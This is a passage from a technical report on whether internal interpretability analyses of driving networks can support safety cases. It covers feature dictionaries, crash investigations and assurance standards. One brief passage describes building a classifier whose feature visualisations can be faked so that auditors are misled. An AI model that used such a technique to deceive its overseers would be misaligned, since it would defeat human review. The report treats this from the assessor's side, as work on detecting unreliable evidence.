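faithfulness = (score with only the circuit − score with everything averaged out) ÷ (full score − score with everything averaged out)

Suppose the detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.90, which drops to 0.10 when an analyst averages out every feature. With only the leg and torso features left, the score is 0.74, so the circuit's faithfulness is 0.64 ÷ 0.80, or 80%. The analyst should also average out only the leg and torso features. If the score is then 0.66, the rest of the network recovers 70% without them. The two figures can add up to more than 100% because the stripes and the body provide overlapping evidence, so the 80% alone doesn't show that the detector relies mostly on legs and torsos, and an analyst who reported only that figure would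 miss the role of the stripes.

Averaging over images can also make a circuit seem more faithful than it is. If its score is 0.2 too high on half of the images and 0.2 too low on the other half, the errors cancel out and its average faithfulness is 100%.

### Three ways to be fooled

An ablation can produce an effect that has nothing to do with how the network normally works. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described this illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023), and a layer with only two numbers, (u, v), is enough to show it. Let u be 1 when stripes are visible, and let the later layers ignore it. Let v feed directly into the pedestrian score, but stay at 0 on all ordinary images. A dictionary might offer d = (1, 1)/√2 as its crosswalk feature, and the label would look right, because the feature is active exactly when there are stripes. The activation for a crosswalk image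 is (1, 0), and removing its component along d gives

(1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (½, −½)

Now v is −½, so the pedestrian score falls and the analyst wrongly concludes that the detector relies on stripes. Erasing the stripes from the image itself would change u from 1 to 0 but leave v and the score unchanged. The ablation lowered the score through a dormant pathway, one that ordinary images never use. Repeating the test with an edited image would expose the mistake.

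Feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate a neuron as strongly as possible, can also mislead. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, built extra circuitry into an image classifier that told these synthetic images apart from photographs. They could then make a neuron's visualisation show almost any image they chose without changing how the classifier treated photographs. A dishonest supplier could do the same. Visualisations can be unreliable even when the supplier is honest, because the team also found that ordinary networks process these synthetic images very differently from photographs through most of their layers.

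The third risk comes from labelling a feature by the inputs that activate it most, because those inputs can't show where the feature should respond but doesn't. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured these failures for a dictionary trained on a language model. For each feature, they gave a second language model 15 passages that activated it, asked for ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature.

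Of 1,347 features that seemed highly interpretable, 82 (6%) responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 responded to a fifth or fewer. In a blind comparison, people judged 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine examples, so the quality of the new passages does not explain the failures.

The 6% figure may well be too low for the features that matter most to safety. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens (words or parts of words) and those that stopped responding when a passage was shortened, which left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. Sensitivity also fell on average as dictionaries grew.

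One known cause is absorption, where a general feature does not activate on some inputs because a more specific feature activates instead. For example, a "maths" feature may not activate on algebra if there is also an "algebra" feature. In a street detector, a "pedestrian" atom might not activate on children because the dictionary also has a "child" atom. An analyst who switched off the pedestrian atom would see no change for children, and might wrongly report that the detector finds them some other way.

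Testing a feature's label on random inputs is not very informative when the feature is rarely active. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) describe a feature that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles, on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither, in which case a label that mentions only Socrates would pass. They also examined hundreds of language-model dictionaries and found that the features contributing most to the activations were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest, a difference that an unweighted average over features hides.

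These measurements all come from text. The nearest equivalent for driving is the weak match that Tao and colleagues found between feature blocks and labelled objects.

### Stability across training runs

Training a sparse autoencoder begins with random numbers. If two starting points lead to different features, some of those features reflect the training run more than the network. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect on several vision models, including a larger version of the DINOv2 model that finds the runways in the Stanford study. It paired the feature directions from two training runs to make their total similarity as high as possible, then averaged the cosine of the angle between partners. Standard autoencoders that allow a fixed number of active features scored 0.54, where identical sets of features would score 1.

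Fel and colleagues suggest that roughly half of the concepts survive a new run. But the average cosine similarity would also be 0.54 if every atom's closest match in the new run were 57 degrees away, and in that case none of the concepts would have survived.

Their remedy ties the atoms to data. In an archetypal dictionary, each atom is a weighted average of real activation vectors:

d = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

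The vectors c are the centres of 32,000 clusters of activations. A relaxed version lets each atom differ slightly from this average. It scored 0.93 for stability and explained 89% of the variance, about as much as the standard dictionary. It was also better at separating objects in artificial collages, with 94% accuracy against 81%.

The stability result has not held up well. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, noticed that every archetypal run began from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training started. The standard dictionaries had begun from different random numbers. Giving a standard dictionary the same head start reversed the ranking:

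| Dictionary for DINOv2 | Starting point | Distance between two runs (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Random | 0.433 |
| Archetypal | Same cluster centres | 0.243 |
| Standard | Same cluster centres | 0.068 |

When Brzozowski and Chung started both types of dictionary at random in a language model, separate runs of the standard type converged faster. After 50 million tokens, the distance between runs was about 0.17 for the standard dictionaries and 0.35 for the archetypal ones. They used only photographs of rabbits for the vision test and tried one group of settings, so the archetypal method may still help elsewhere. But the 0.93 isn't evidence that independent runs find the same atoms. A shared starting point is still useful because it lets an assessor reproduce a developer's dictionary.

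### Do matching features do the same thing?

Even two atoms that point the same way may be active on different parts of an image. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, therefore compared what the atoms do. Li switched off a feature in one dictionary, switched off its partner in another, and recorded how each ablation changed the vision model's output:

error = (squared difference between the two changes) ÷ (squared size of the first change)

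A pair passes if the error is at most 0.25, which means that the difference is no more than half the size of the first change. Li trained five dictionaries for each of three set-ups and tested 2,560 pairs in each:

| Set-up | Features active per vector | Variance unexplained | Pairs that pass | Features that pass in all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, middle layer, 6,144 features | 552 | 10.5% | 12% | 8% |
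| SigLIP, late layer, 6,144 features | 223 | 9.6% | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, late layer, 3,072 features | 76 | 4.5% | 70% | 58% |

SigLIP is a vision model trained on captioned pictures. When Li shuffled the partners at random, none of the 4,608 pairs passed, so the original matches are far better than chance. But they are still far from reliable, since 208 of the 512 pairs whose directions agreed well in the middle layer of DINOv2 failed.

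A formula in the paper shows how that happens. At the layer where the analyst makes the change, the error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how closely the features' strengths agree across image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the directions nearly coincide (c = 0.95) and the features are equally strong (r = 1), but they are often active on different patches (ρ = 0.6), the error is 0.86 and the pair fails badly. Raising ρ to 0.95 brings the error down to about 0.2. Comparing directions alone, as most stability studies do, leaves out ρ.

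Li tested whether features without a good partner had been split into several features in the other dictionary. Fitting a weighted mixture of all the other dictionary's features gave a good match for very few of the failed pairs.

Stability depends heavily on the dictionary's settings. On the same late layer of DINOv2, halving the number of features raised the pass rate from 41% to 70%. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that about 64% of features were stable across runs when 64 could be active at once, 56% with 128, and almost none with 256. A developer could therefore report high or low stability for the same network, depending on the dictionary used.

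Features that don't recur may also be the ones a safety engineer most wants to see. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict outputs. The unstable ones had little effect individually and responded mostly to infrequent surface patterns in text. This is reassuring about average behaviour, but less so about a hazard that arises once in 100,000 km, because a feature behind it would also be rare.

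### Dictionary size and the search for basic units

An assessor would like to know whether an analysis has covered all of a network's features, but the answer depends on the size of the dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that no size is the right one.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they held information the smaller dictionary had missed, which shows that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. The paper then trained a second dictionary on the feature directions of the first, and many of them split into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Larger dictionaries therefore don't provide indivisible units either.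 The experiments used language models, but the argument doesn't depend on text.

For the crosswalk detector, a small dictionary might have a single atom for road markings, which a reviewer would accept as sensible for a driving network to represent. A larger dictionary might separate zebra stripes from lane lines and show that only the stripes raise the pedestrian score.

An assessor can partly address this by asking for several dictionaries of different sizes. A suspicious feature in any one of them is worth testing as a possible hazard, but a finding that the developer uses to support a claim about how the detector works should recur in most of them.

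### What the unexplained tenth can hide

Developers usually report completeness as the share of variance that a dictionary explains. The runway dictionary explains more than 90%, and Li's dictionaries explain between 89.5% and 95.5%. These figures can be high even when a dictionary explains rare inputs poorly, because variance is averaged over all inputs and rare ones hardly affect it.

Let the activation vectors in a layer have a total variance of 100, of which the dictionary explains 90. Now add a feature that is active in one patch out of 10,000, with a strength of 10. That makes it as large as a typical activation vector, so it can dominate the patch where it appears. Its contribution to the total variance is roughly

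(how often it is active) × (strength)² = 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01

A dictionary with no atom for this feature explains 0.01 percentage points less of the total squared length. The unexplained 10 units could come from 1,000 such features. On patches where one of them is active, the activation's squared length is about 200, and the dictionary still explains only 90 units, so the share explained falls to 45%.

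Training makes the omission likely, because an autoencoder learns to use its limited number of atoms where they reduce the average error most. A feature active in 1% of patches with a strength of only 3 contributes 0.09 to that error, nine times as much as the rare feature. The more common feature will usually get an atom first, even if it represents asphalt texture and the rare one represents a person lying in the road.

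Variance also measures the size of a component of the activation, not its effect on the output. A small component can decide the output if the next layer gives it a large weight, and a large one may have no effect. A more direct test is to replace the activations with the dictionary's reconstruction and see how much worse the network performs. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which inserting a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4 reduced its performance to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. They add that researchers can partly predict the reconstruction errors from the activations, which suggests that dictionaries systematically miss some structure.

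The training images also limit what a dictionary can contain. Sharkey and colleagues describe dictionaries that lacked good features for a chatbot's refusals when trained on general text but had them when trained on chat transcripts. Similarly, a dictionary fitted to ordinary street scenes might have no atom for flooded roads, even if the detector represents them.

A dictionary also covers only the activations at the layers it was trained on. The weights determine how one layer's activations are turned into the next layer's, and concept circuits trace only part of that computation.

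An assessor could ask for more informative figures, such as the variance explained at night, in rain, or on the worst 0.1% of images. The images that a dictionary reconstructs worst are also worth inspecting, because an assessor can find them without first guessing what is unusual about them.

### Imperfect instruments with known error rates

Engineers often rely on imperfect instruments. An ultrasonic scan may miss a fifth of the small cracks in a wing, but an airline that knows this rate can still use it by scanning often enough to catch a crack before it grows. Similarly, an internal analysis that misses half of a detector's flaws could support a safety case if the developer knew the miss rate.

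Nobody knows how often a sparse dictionary misses flaws in a perception system. Li's pass rates measure how often two dictionaries agree, but both may lack an atom for the same flaw. The sensitivity figures come from language models and exclude rare features. The pass rates also differ by a factor of nearly six across three set-ups, so a developer couldn't rely on a rate from a published study and would have to measure it on their own detector, using planted flaws.

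Unknown error rates matter less if the analysis only suggests what to test, provided that nobody treats a clean result as evidence of safety.

### Written reasoning in driving models

Some driving networks now generate a written reason before they plan a path, which would seem to make internal analysis unnecessary. NVIDIA's *What are the top AV development tools for manufacturers who need interpretable* (2026) presents the reasoning traces of the company's Alpamayo models as a way to audit "exactly why" a car made a decision and to help manufacturers meet certification requirements.

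Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether a model's planned path follows from its written reasoning. They replaced the model's reason with one that called for a different manoeuvre, and subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. In Alpamayo-1.5 the path moved by an average of 0.64 metres, about a fifth of the 3.28 metres it moved when they blanked out the cameras. When the unedited text announced a move to the left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, and in 59 of 121 for an older version, Alpamayo-R1, both about the rate expected by chance.

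The left-right test may be slightly too strict, because a car that nudges right on a road that bends left can still end up to the left. But another model, AutoVLA, matched its stated direction in 187 of 202 scenes from a different set of recordings.

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Uber, takes a more favourable view of Alpamayo. When the researchers inserted a sentence about a car ahead while Alpamayo-1.5 drove along an empty simulated road, it travelled 20 metres less than usual over six seconds. Telling it to accelerate had the opposite effect on its planned path. The simulator looks unlike the real roads on which Alpamayo trained, which may have made the text influence the model more than it normally would, so the researchers treat the size of the effect as an upper limit.

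Another model, ORION, gave an odder result. One of its own reasons made it plan a shorter path, and the effect was the same when the words were shuffled into nonsense. Repeating the single word "depicts" had nearly twice the effect.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, the meaning of the text influences Alpamayo-1.5, and more consistently than it influences the older version. Neither shows that the text gives the whole reason for the model's behavior. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models and found that those that answered questions about causes in a scene more accurately were no better at adjusting their paths when the scene changed. These studies tested models earlier than Alpamayo 2 Super, the successor that NVIDIA has since released for commercial use, according to a news item on the Chinese technology site 钛媒体 (*英伟达发布Alpamayo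 2 Super自动驾驶模型，开放商业授权助推Robotaxi规模化部署*).

A simpler difficulty for perception systems is that a model's stated reason can be fully consistent with its behavior and still not explain an error. For example, a model that has failed to detect a pedestrian away from a crosswalk will probably write that the road is clear and drive on, with nothing in its reason or path to show that the missing crosswalk stripes affected detection.

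## What crash investigations, recalls and a road trial show

Crash investigators trace an injury back to its causes, so their reports can show how much of a failure came from a neural network and how much from the ordinary software around it, a missing requirement, or the people who operate and oversee the car. Analyzing the network before the crash could have revealed only faults in the network. In two well-documented collisions between self-driving cars and pedestrians, most of the known causes were outside the network.

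### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

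The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a speed of 44 mph. Full braking at any time in the next 3.5 seconds would have stopped the car before it reached her. The system tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
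| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it had no record of her steady movement across the road. It usually treated her as stationary until it collected new positions. The software also assigned the goal of crossing only to pedestrians near a crosswalk. It could have predicted a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured speed, but only if it had kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

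When the system recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried about false alarms, and it expected the human operator to step in. Both before and after the delay, preventing the collision would have required harder braking than Uber's software permitted. The software was not designed to brake hard just to soften an impact, so it planned only a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph. Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment of recognition would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached full force at once. The reduction would have been smaller in practice because the software also limited how quickly braking could build up.

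The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. She had been streaming a video on her phone. The agency also blamed Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of operators. Uber had disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking, and about five months before the crash it had reduced the crew from two operators to one.

Of these causes, only the changing classification might lie in a learned network. In describing how the system classified objects, the NTSB covers the sensors, the possible classes and the priority given to recent observations, but not what the classifier had learned. In one passage it says the system failed to classify her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and adds that the design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Elsewhere it lists the misclassification and the lack of a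 jaywalking goal as separate problems.

If the classifier depended on crosswalks, this real car had the same fault as the crosswalk detector, and an analyst might have found a crosswalk feature that raised the pedestrian score. If the bicycle confused the classifier, the analyst would instead have had to notice that wheel features lowered that score. Both explanations are guesses, but engineers could have tested them by replaying the sensor data without the bicycle, or with a crosswalk added to the map.

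Uber also had simpler ways to find the danger. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, its operators reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from junctions, and their training covered jaywalkers. Staff knew about the hazard, but the software's requirements didn't cover it. The system's logs recorded every class and predicted path in plain words. A count of how often objects changed class would probably have exposed the instability, and would have made a good safety performance indicator of the kind UL 4600 describes.

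Uber later made the software keep an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalkers, removed the delay and let the car brake to soften an unavoidable impact. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a version from September 2018 recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. So many things had changed by then that the simulation can't show how much of the improvement came from better classification.

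### San Francisco, 2023

The second crash involved a robotaxi with nobody inside. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from two reports commissioned by the robotaxi's operator, Cruise, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

On 2 October 2023, the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a traffic light. A woman was crossing against the signal on the crosswalk at the far side of the junction. She passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, and she ended up in the robotaxi's lane.

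The robotaxi's software predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that the two might collide. It stopped tracking her continuously 0.9 seconds after the Nissan hit her. She entered the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. Immediate braking would still have avoided contact, but the software didn't command braking until about half a second later. By then it was recognising her only intermittently, and it braked because something occupied the space ahead.

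The front of the car hit her at 18.6 mph and a wheel ran over her, but the collision software registered an impact from the side. The car stopped for a twentieth of a second and then began to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again because a wheel was slipping against her body. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. She survived with serious injuries.

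According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three technical errors: the system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was. Koopman says Exponent found no hardware or software failure. That puts the crash within the scope of ISO 21448, so Koopman describes it as a matter of functional insufficiencies.

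Koopman identifies one learned component, which correctly predicted that the woman would be out of the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived. But the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. An analyst studying the prediction network would have found it working well, because the fault was in what the planner was allowed to do with its output.

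The loss of tracking is a better candidate for a network fault. If the detector relied on upright posture, an analyst might have found features for standing and walking people, switched them off and seen the pedestrian score collapse. That would have been a reason to test the detector on people who are falling or lying down. But the training data probably contained few people who had just been hit by a car, so the network may have had no feature for them, and an analyst reading through a dictionary of its features would not see that one was missing. Part of the difficulty was physical, because the car's body hid much of the woman from its lidar.

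Test driving would have been a very slow way to find the flaw. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have recurred once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million to 300 million miles without such a collision to show that its rate was lower. A staged test with a dummy under the bumper would have taken an afternoon, but someone would have had to think of the scenario first.

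### Sorting the causes

| Where the fault lay | Tempe | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| **Learned network** | Possibly the changing classification | Possibly the loss of tracking |
| **Surrounding software** | Discarded positions; suppressed braking | Frontal impact registered as a side impact; mapping error |
| **Missing requirement** | People crossing away from crosswalks | Collisions between other road users; slowing for a person in a crosswalk |
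| **Operation and oversight** | Distracted operator; smaller crew; poor risk assessment | Car moved again before remote staff could assess the crash |

Some of these placements are judgements. For example, the impact classifier in San Francisco might also have been a learned network, in which case there would have been more to analyse internally. The top row uses "possibly" because neither investigation made much public about the networks.

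Recall filings contain even less detail. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled 950 units of its driving software. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the company said that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, and that the car would have stayed where it was with the updated software. In the field for the cause of the defect, Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported".

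It did the same in at least two other filings. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* concerns cars that could wrongly predict how articulated vehicles move. A learned predictor might make this mistake because its training data contained too few of these vehicles, and an analyst could look for features that represent the joint between the two sections. A hand-written formula that treated every vehicle as one rigid body could make the same mistake, but there would be no network to analyse. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking, sometimes in response to a perceived risk ahead. Information about what the system perceived, and why, is missing.

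A regulator who wanted to know how often networks are at fault could start by requiring an answer in that field. Even a choice of "training data", "hand-written code" or "missing requirement" would be useful.

### Failures that stay out of the records

Most failures are never investigated. While looking into the Tempe crash, the NTSB learned of 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Most were minor rear-end collisions, but in one a car drove into a bollard in a bicycle lane. The investigators also learned that no Arizona authority had collected safety information from the companies testing there.

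Companies also influence what becomes public after a serious crash. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, the state said, the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise acknowledged this in its own statement. The law firm that investigated for Cruise also represented General Motors, Cruise's owner. Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about GM's. Exponent's technical report is public only in redacted form.

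These records can establish that a type of failure happens and the order of events in it, but not what share of all failures it makes up. Two crashes are far too few to estimate how often a network is the cause. The records also leave out every case in which a network was wrong but something else prevented harm.

### A car that stopped for the wrong reason

Researchers from MIT and the driverless-car company Motional found such a case on a closed course. Their car stopped safely for a cyclist in every test, although its planning network had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist. They noticed this because they had rebuilt the network to display the concepts behind its decisions.

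Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, call the design a concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. It starts from a planner trained on 80 hours of expert human driving. The planner takes a list of objects from the perception system, generates candidate paths and condenses each path and its surroundings into a vector z. A final layer R turns z into a score for how human-like the path is, and the car follows the path with the highest score. CW-Net replaces that final layer with two new ones:

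original planner: score = R(z)

CW-Net: c = C(z), then score = R′(c)

Layer C is a classifier, and each number in c stands for a named concept such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". Layer R′ receives only those numbers, so two paths with identical concept values must get identical scores. The team trained C on labelled driving scenes and trained R′ to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports a training set of 130 million examples.

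Driving performance in simulation stayed within 1% of the original. On scenes held back from training, C detected 77% of the concepts that were present, but roughly three out of four concepts it reported were absent according to the labels (23% precision).

In the cyclist tests, the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The safety driver noticed this and began switching on self-driving at lower speeds. The team then found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input for cyclists. Separate hand-written safety rules had been stopping the car.

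The display showed that something was wrong but not what caused it. Too few cyclists in the training scenes or a poor concept classifier could have produced the same low reading, and it took a separate analysis to find the missing input. A review of the planner's inputs might have caught the problem without using concepts, but evidently nobody had noticed it before.

In another test, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. On the display, the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose just before each stop, though there was no vehicle. When the team removed the cone, the car stopped in the same place, and its speed and concept values followed nearly the same pattern. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can't explain why the planner treated an empty road as if it held a stopped vehicle.

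The car also got stuck near a passenger pick-up zone, where the reading for "close to another vehicle" was high. The driver suspected the zone was the cause, but after he moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the reading fell and the car drove on. This is weaker evidence than the test with the cone, because moving the car changed more than its distance from the parked vehicles. A more direct check would be to leave the car where it was, lower the concept's value inside the network and see whether the chosen path changed.

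### How far the trial reaches

The CW-Net trial covered three situations, with one type of planner and experienced safety drivers. CW-Net probably did not control a car in public traffic. Kenny and colleagues state in the 2024 version of their paper that all the driving tests took place on a closed course or private lot. Tomov (2026), in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, writes for Motional that the team collected data on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, but a person was driving the car during the public-road recordings, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

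In the 2024 version, the team also tested the explanations online with 120 people, who went through reconstructions of the three events and rated how much they agreed with the driver's mistaken first guess. Those who saw the CW-Net explanation gave an average rating of 3.37, compared with 5.46 for those who saw a generic one. The difference is large, but in all three events the CW-Net explanation pointed people away from the mistaken guess. People might be just as ready to believe a misleading display, and with a precision of 23% they would see many wrong labels.

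The final version, which *Nature* published in September 2026, uses different samples. The Rundown reports one study with nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another with 99 participants that compared the concepts with information about speed and steering. Both studies found that explanations helped people predict the car's behaviour, but neither measured crashes.

Drivers also needed time to interpret the probabilities, and the researchers warn that a production display must not distract. The Tempe crash shows the risk of distraction. Uber's operators had a tablet to attend to, and the NTSB found that they had to look away from the road to use it. For now, the concept readings seem more useful to engineers reviewing recordings afterwards than to drivers who have only seconds to brake.

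### Concepts built in and features found afterwards

*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes interpretable design from methods that explain or validate an existing model. CW-Net is mostly an example of interpretable design, although its designers add the concept layer to a network that is already trained. An assessor would have to evaluate the rebuilt network, because evidence about its decisions doesn't automatically apply to the original planner.

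CW-Net computes the scores of candidate paths entirely from its built-in concepts, so an engineer can change a concept's value and calculate exactly how the scores change. A sparse dictionary learned after training can't guarantee that the scores depend only on the concepts it captures, because the network can still use whatever the dictionary missed.

The concept names may not describe everything the layer carries. The final layer receives graded numbers instead of yes-or-no answers, and small differences between them can hold other information. CW-Net chose nearly the same paths as the original planner even though its concepts were often wrong, which suggests that it relies on such differences. A reading of 80% for "approaching stopped vehicle" is part of the reason for braking, but it may represent something broader than a stopped vehicle.

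The larger drawback for unknown hazards is that, as with TCAV, the designers have to choose the concepts in advance, so the layer would have one for crosswalk stripes only if they had thought of it. CW-Net also takes as input the list of objects that perception has already produced. If the crosswalk detector left a pedestrian off that list, the display would show a low value for any pedestrian concept, as it does for an empty road.

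## How an internal analysis could enter a safety case

Neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600 prohibits a developer from offering an internal analysis as evidence. The developer still has to convince an assessor that the analysis is correct and relevant to safety. Guidance written for machine learning is clearer about relevance than about correctness.

### What existing guidance asks of an explanation

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) examines the obstacles to certifying learned systems. The group, which included engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and the French railway SNCF, thought explanations could give a certification authority confidence in a design, but found that engineers still lacked concrete methods for showing that an explanation is correct. They suggested rebuilding a causal model of what the network does, or attaching a measure of confidence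 to each explanation. They left open how far certification needs explanations and when an assessor should accept one.

Delseny and colleagues also ask who would use the explanation. A driver who has to take over within seconds doesn't need the network's internal logic, and showing it might do harm. An accident investigator needs to know the root cause and the other situations in which the system would fail the same way. Internal analysis could help most with finding those situations, because a single misused feature may cause failures that look unrelated.

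The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a detailed procedure for building a safety case for a learned component. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) divide it into six stages, each with a reusable pattern of argument: scope, requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. They stress that a safety claim makes sense only for a particular system, role and environment.

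The 2021 AMLAS guidance, as quoted in *Ethical Assurance* (2021), calls interpretability a "soft constraint". Interpretability may be crucial to whether people accept a component, but a developer who makes it a safety requirement has to link it clearly to safety outcomes. Requiring that the detector miss no more people away from crosswalks than on them would meet that condition, but requiring only that an assessor can understand the detector would not.

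ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is designed to set them. TR 5469 treats the degree of transparency and explainability as a factor in risk, and it sorts AI technologies into three classes: those that existing safety standards can handle, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods are known. A pedestrian detector is clearly not in the first class, and whether it belongs in the second depends partly on how far engineers can trust methods such as internal analysis.

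For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 followed in December 2024 and calls for an assurance argument covering a vehicle's AI components. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a provisional document that ISO must eventually convert into another type or withdraw. In aviation, the industry bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process standard for products that use machine learning. It would be used alongside guidance from EASA, which already expects explanations for engineers and investigators.

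### A pattern for claiming that a network is interpretable

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, offer an argument template for developers who want to use explanations as evidence. According to *Ethical Assurance*, the template's top claim has three blanks and states that a given model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context. The context includes the time, setting and audience. Before filling in the blanks, the developer has to ask why the project needs interpretability.

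For the crosswalk detector, the completed claim might read, "The pedestrian detector is sufficiently interpretable, through ablation of its features, for an assessor to judge before release whether it relies on road markings." Each part of the claim restricts which evidence counts, so even a clear saliency map would not support it if the map was made for a driver.

Ward writes in the University of York guide *Interpretability requirements* that developers mostly need to understand a model's general logic, whereas users need explanations of single decisions. The university's *Interpretability techniques* distinguishes understanding what went wrong from predicting and preventing future harm. An assessor deciding on a system's release needs to predict and prevent harm, which is harder because there is no failure to start from.

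A detector can be sufficiently interpretable and still be dangerous. If the analysis shows beyond doubt that the detector needs stripes to find people, it should not go on the road. The interpretability claim therefore has to support a separate claim about what the detector does.

### The safety case for SMIRK

The published safety case for SMIRK is complete enough to show where that other claim would go. SMIRK brakes a simulated car for pedestrians on country roads. When its radar predicts a collision within four seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a YOLOv5 detector with about 7.5 million parameters. If the detector finds a pedestrian, a "safety cage" checks that the image resembles the training data and that the object obeys simple rules, such as being on the ground. The car brakes only if the object passes every check.

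Borg and colleagues chose a very narrow operational design domain (ODD). It covers single-lane asphalt roads through green fields, in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. It doesn't mention crosswalks.

They followed AMLAS, which calls for 34 separate items of evidence. The top claim is that the detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it within the ODD. Below this are claims about the two hazards, missed pedestrians and braking for no reason. The claim about missed pedestrians rests on two groups of requirements:

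- Performance requirements set numerical limits, such as a miss rate of no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- Robustness requirements say what must not matter. The detector has to find upright pedestrians whatever their pose, size or appearance.

Engineers who had not developed the detector then tested it on images not used in its training. It missed a pedestrian within 50 metres in 165 of 92,592 images, or 0.18%, far below the limit.

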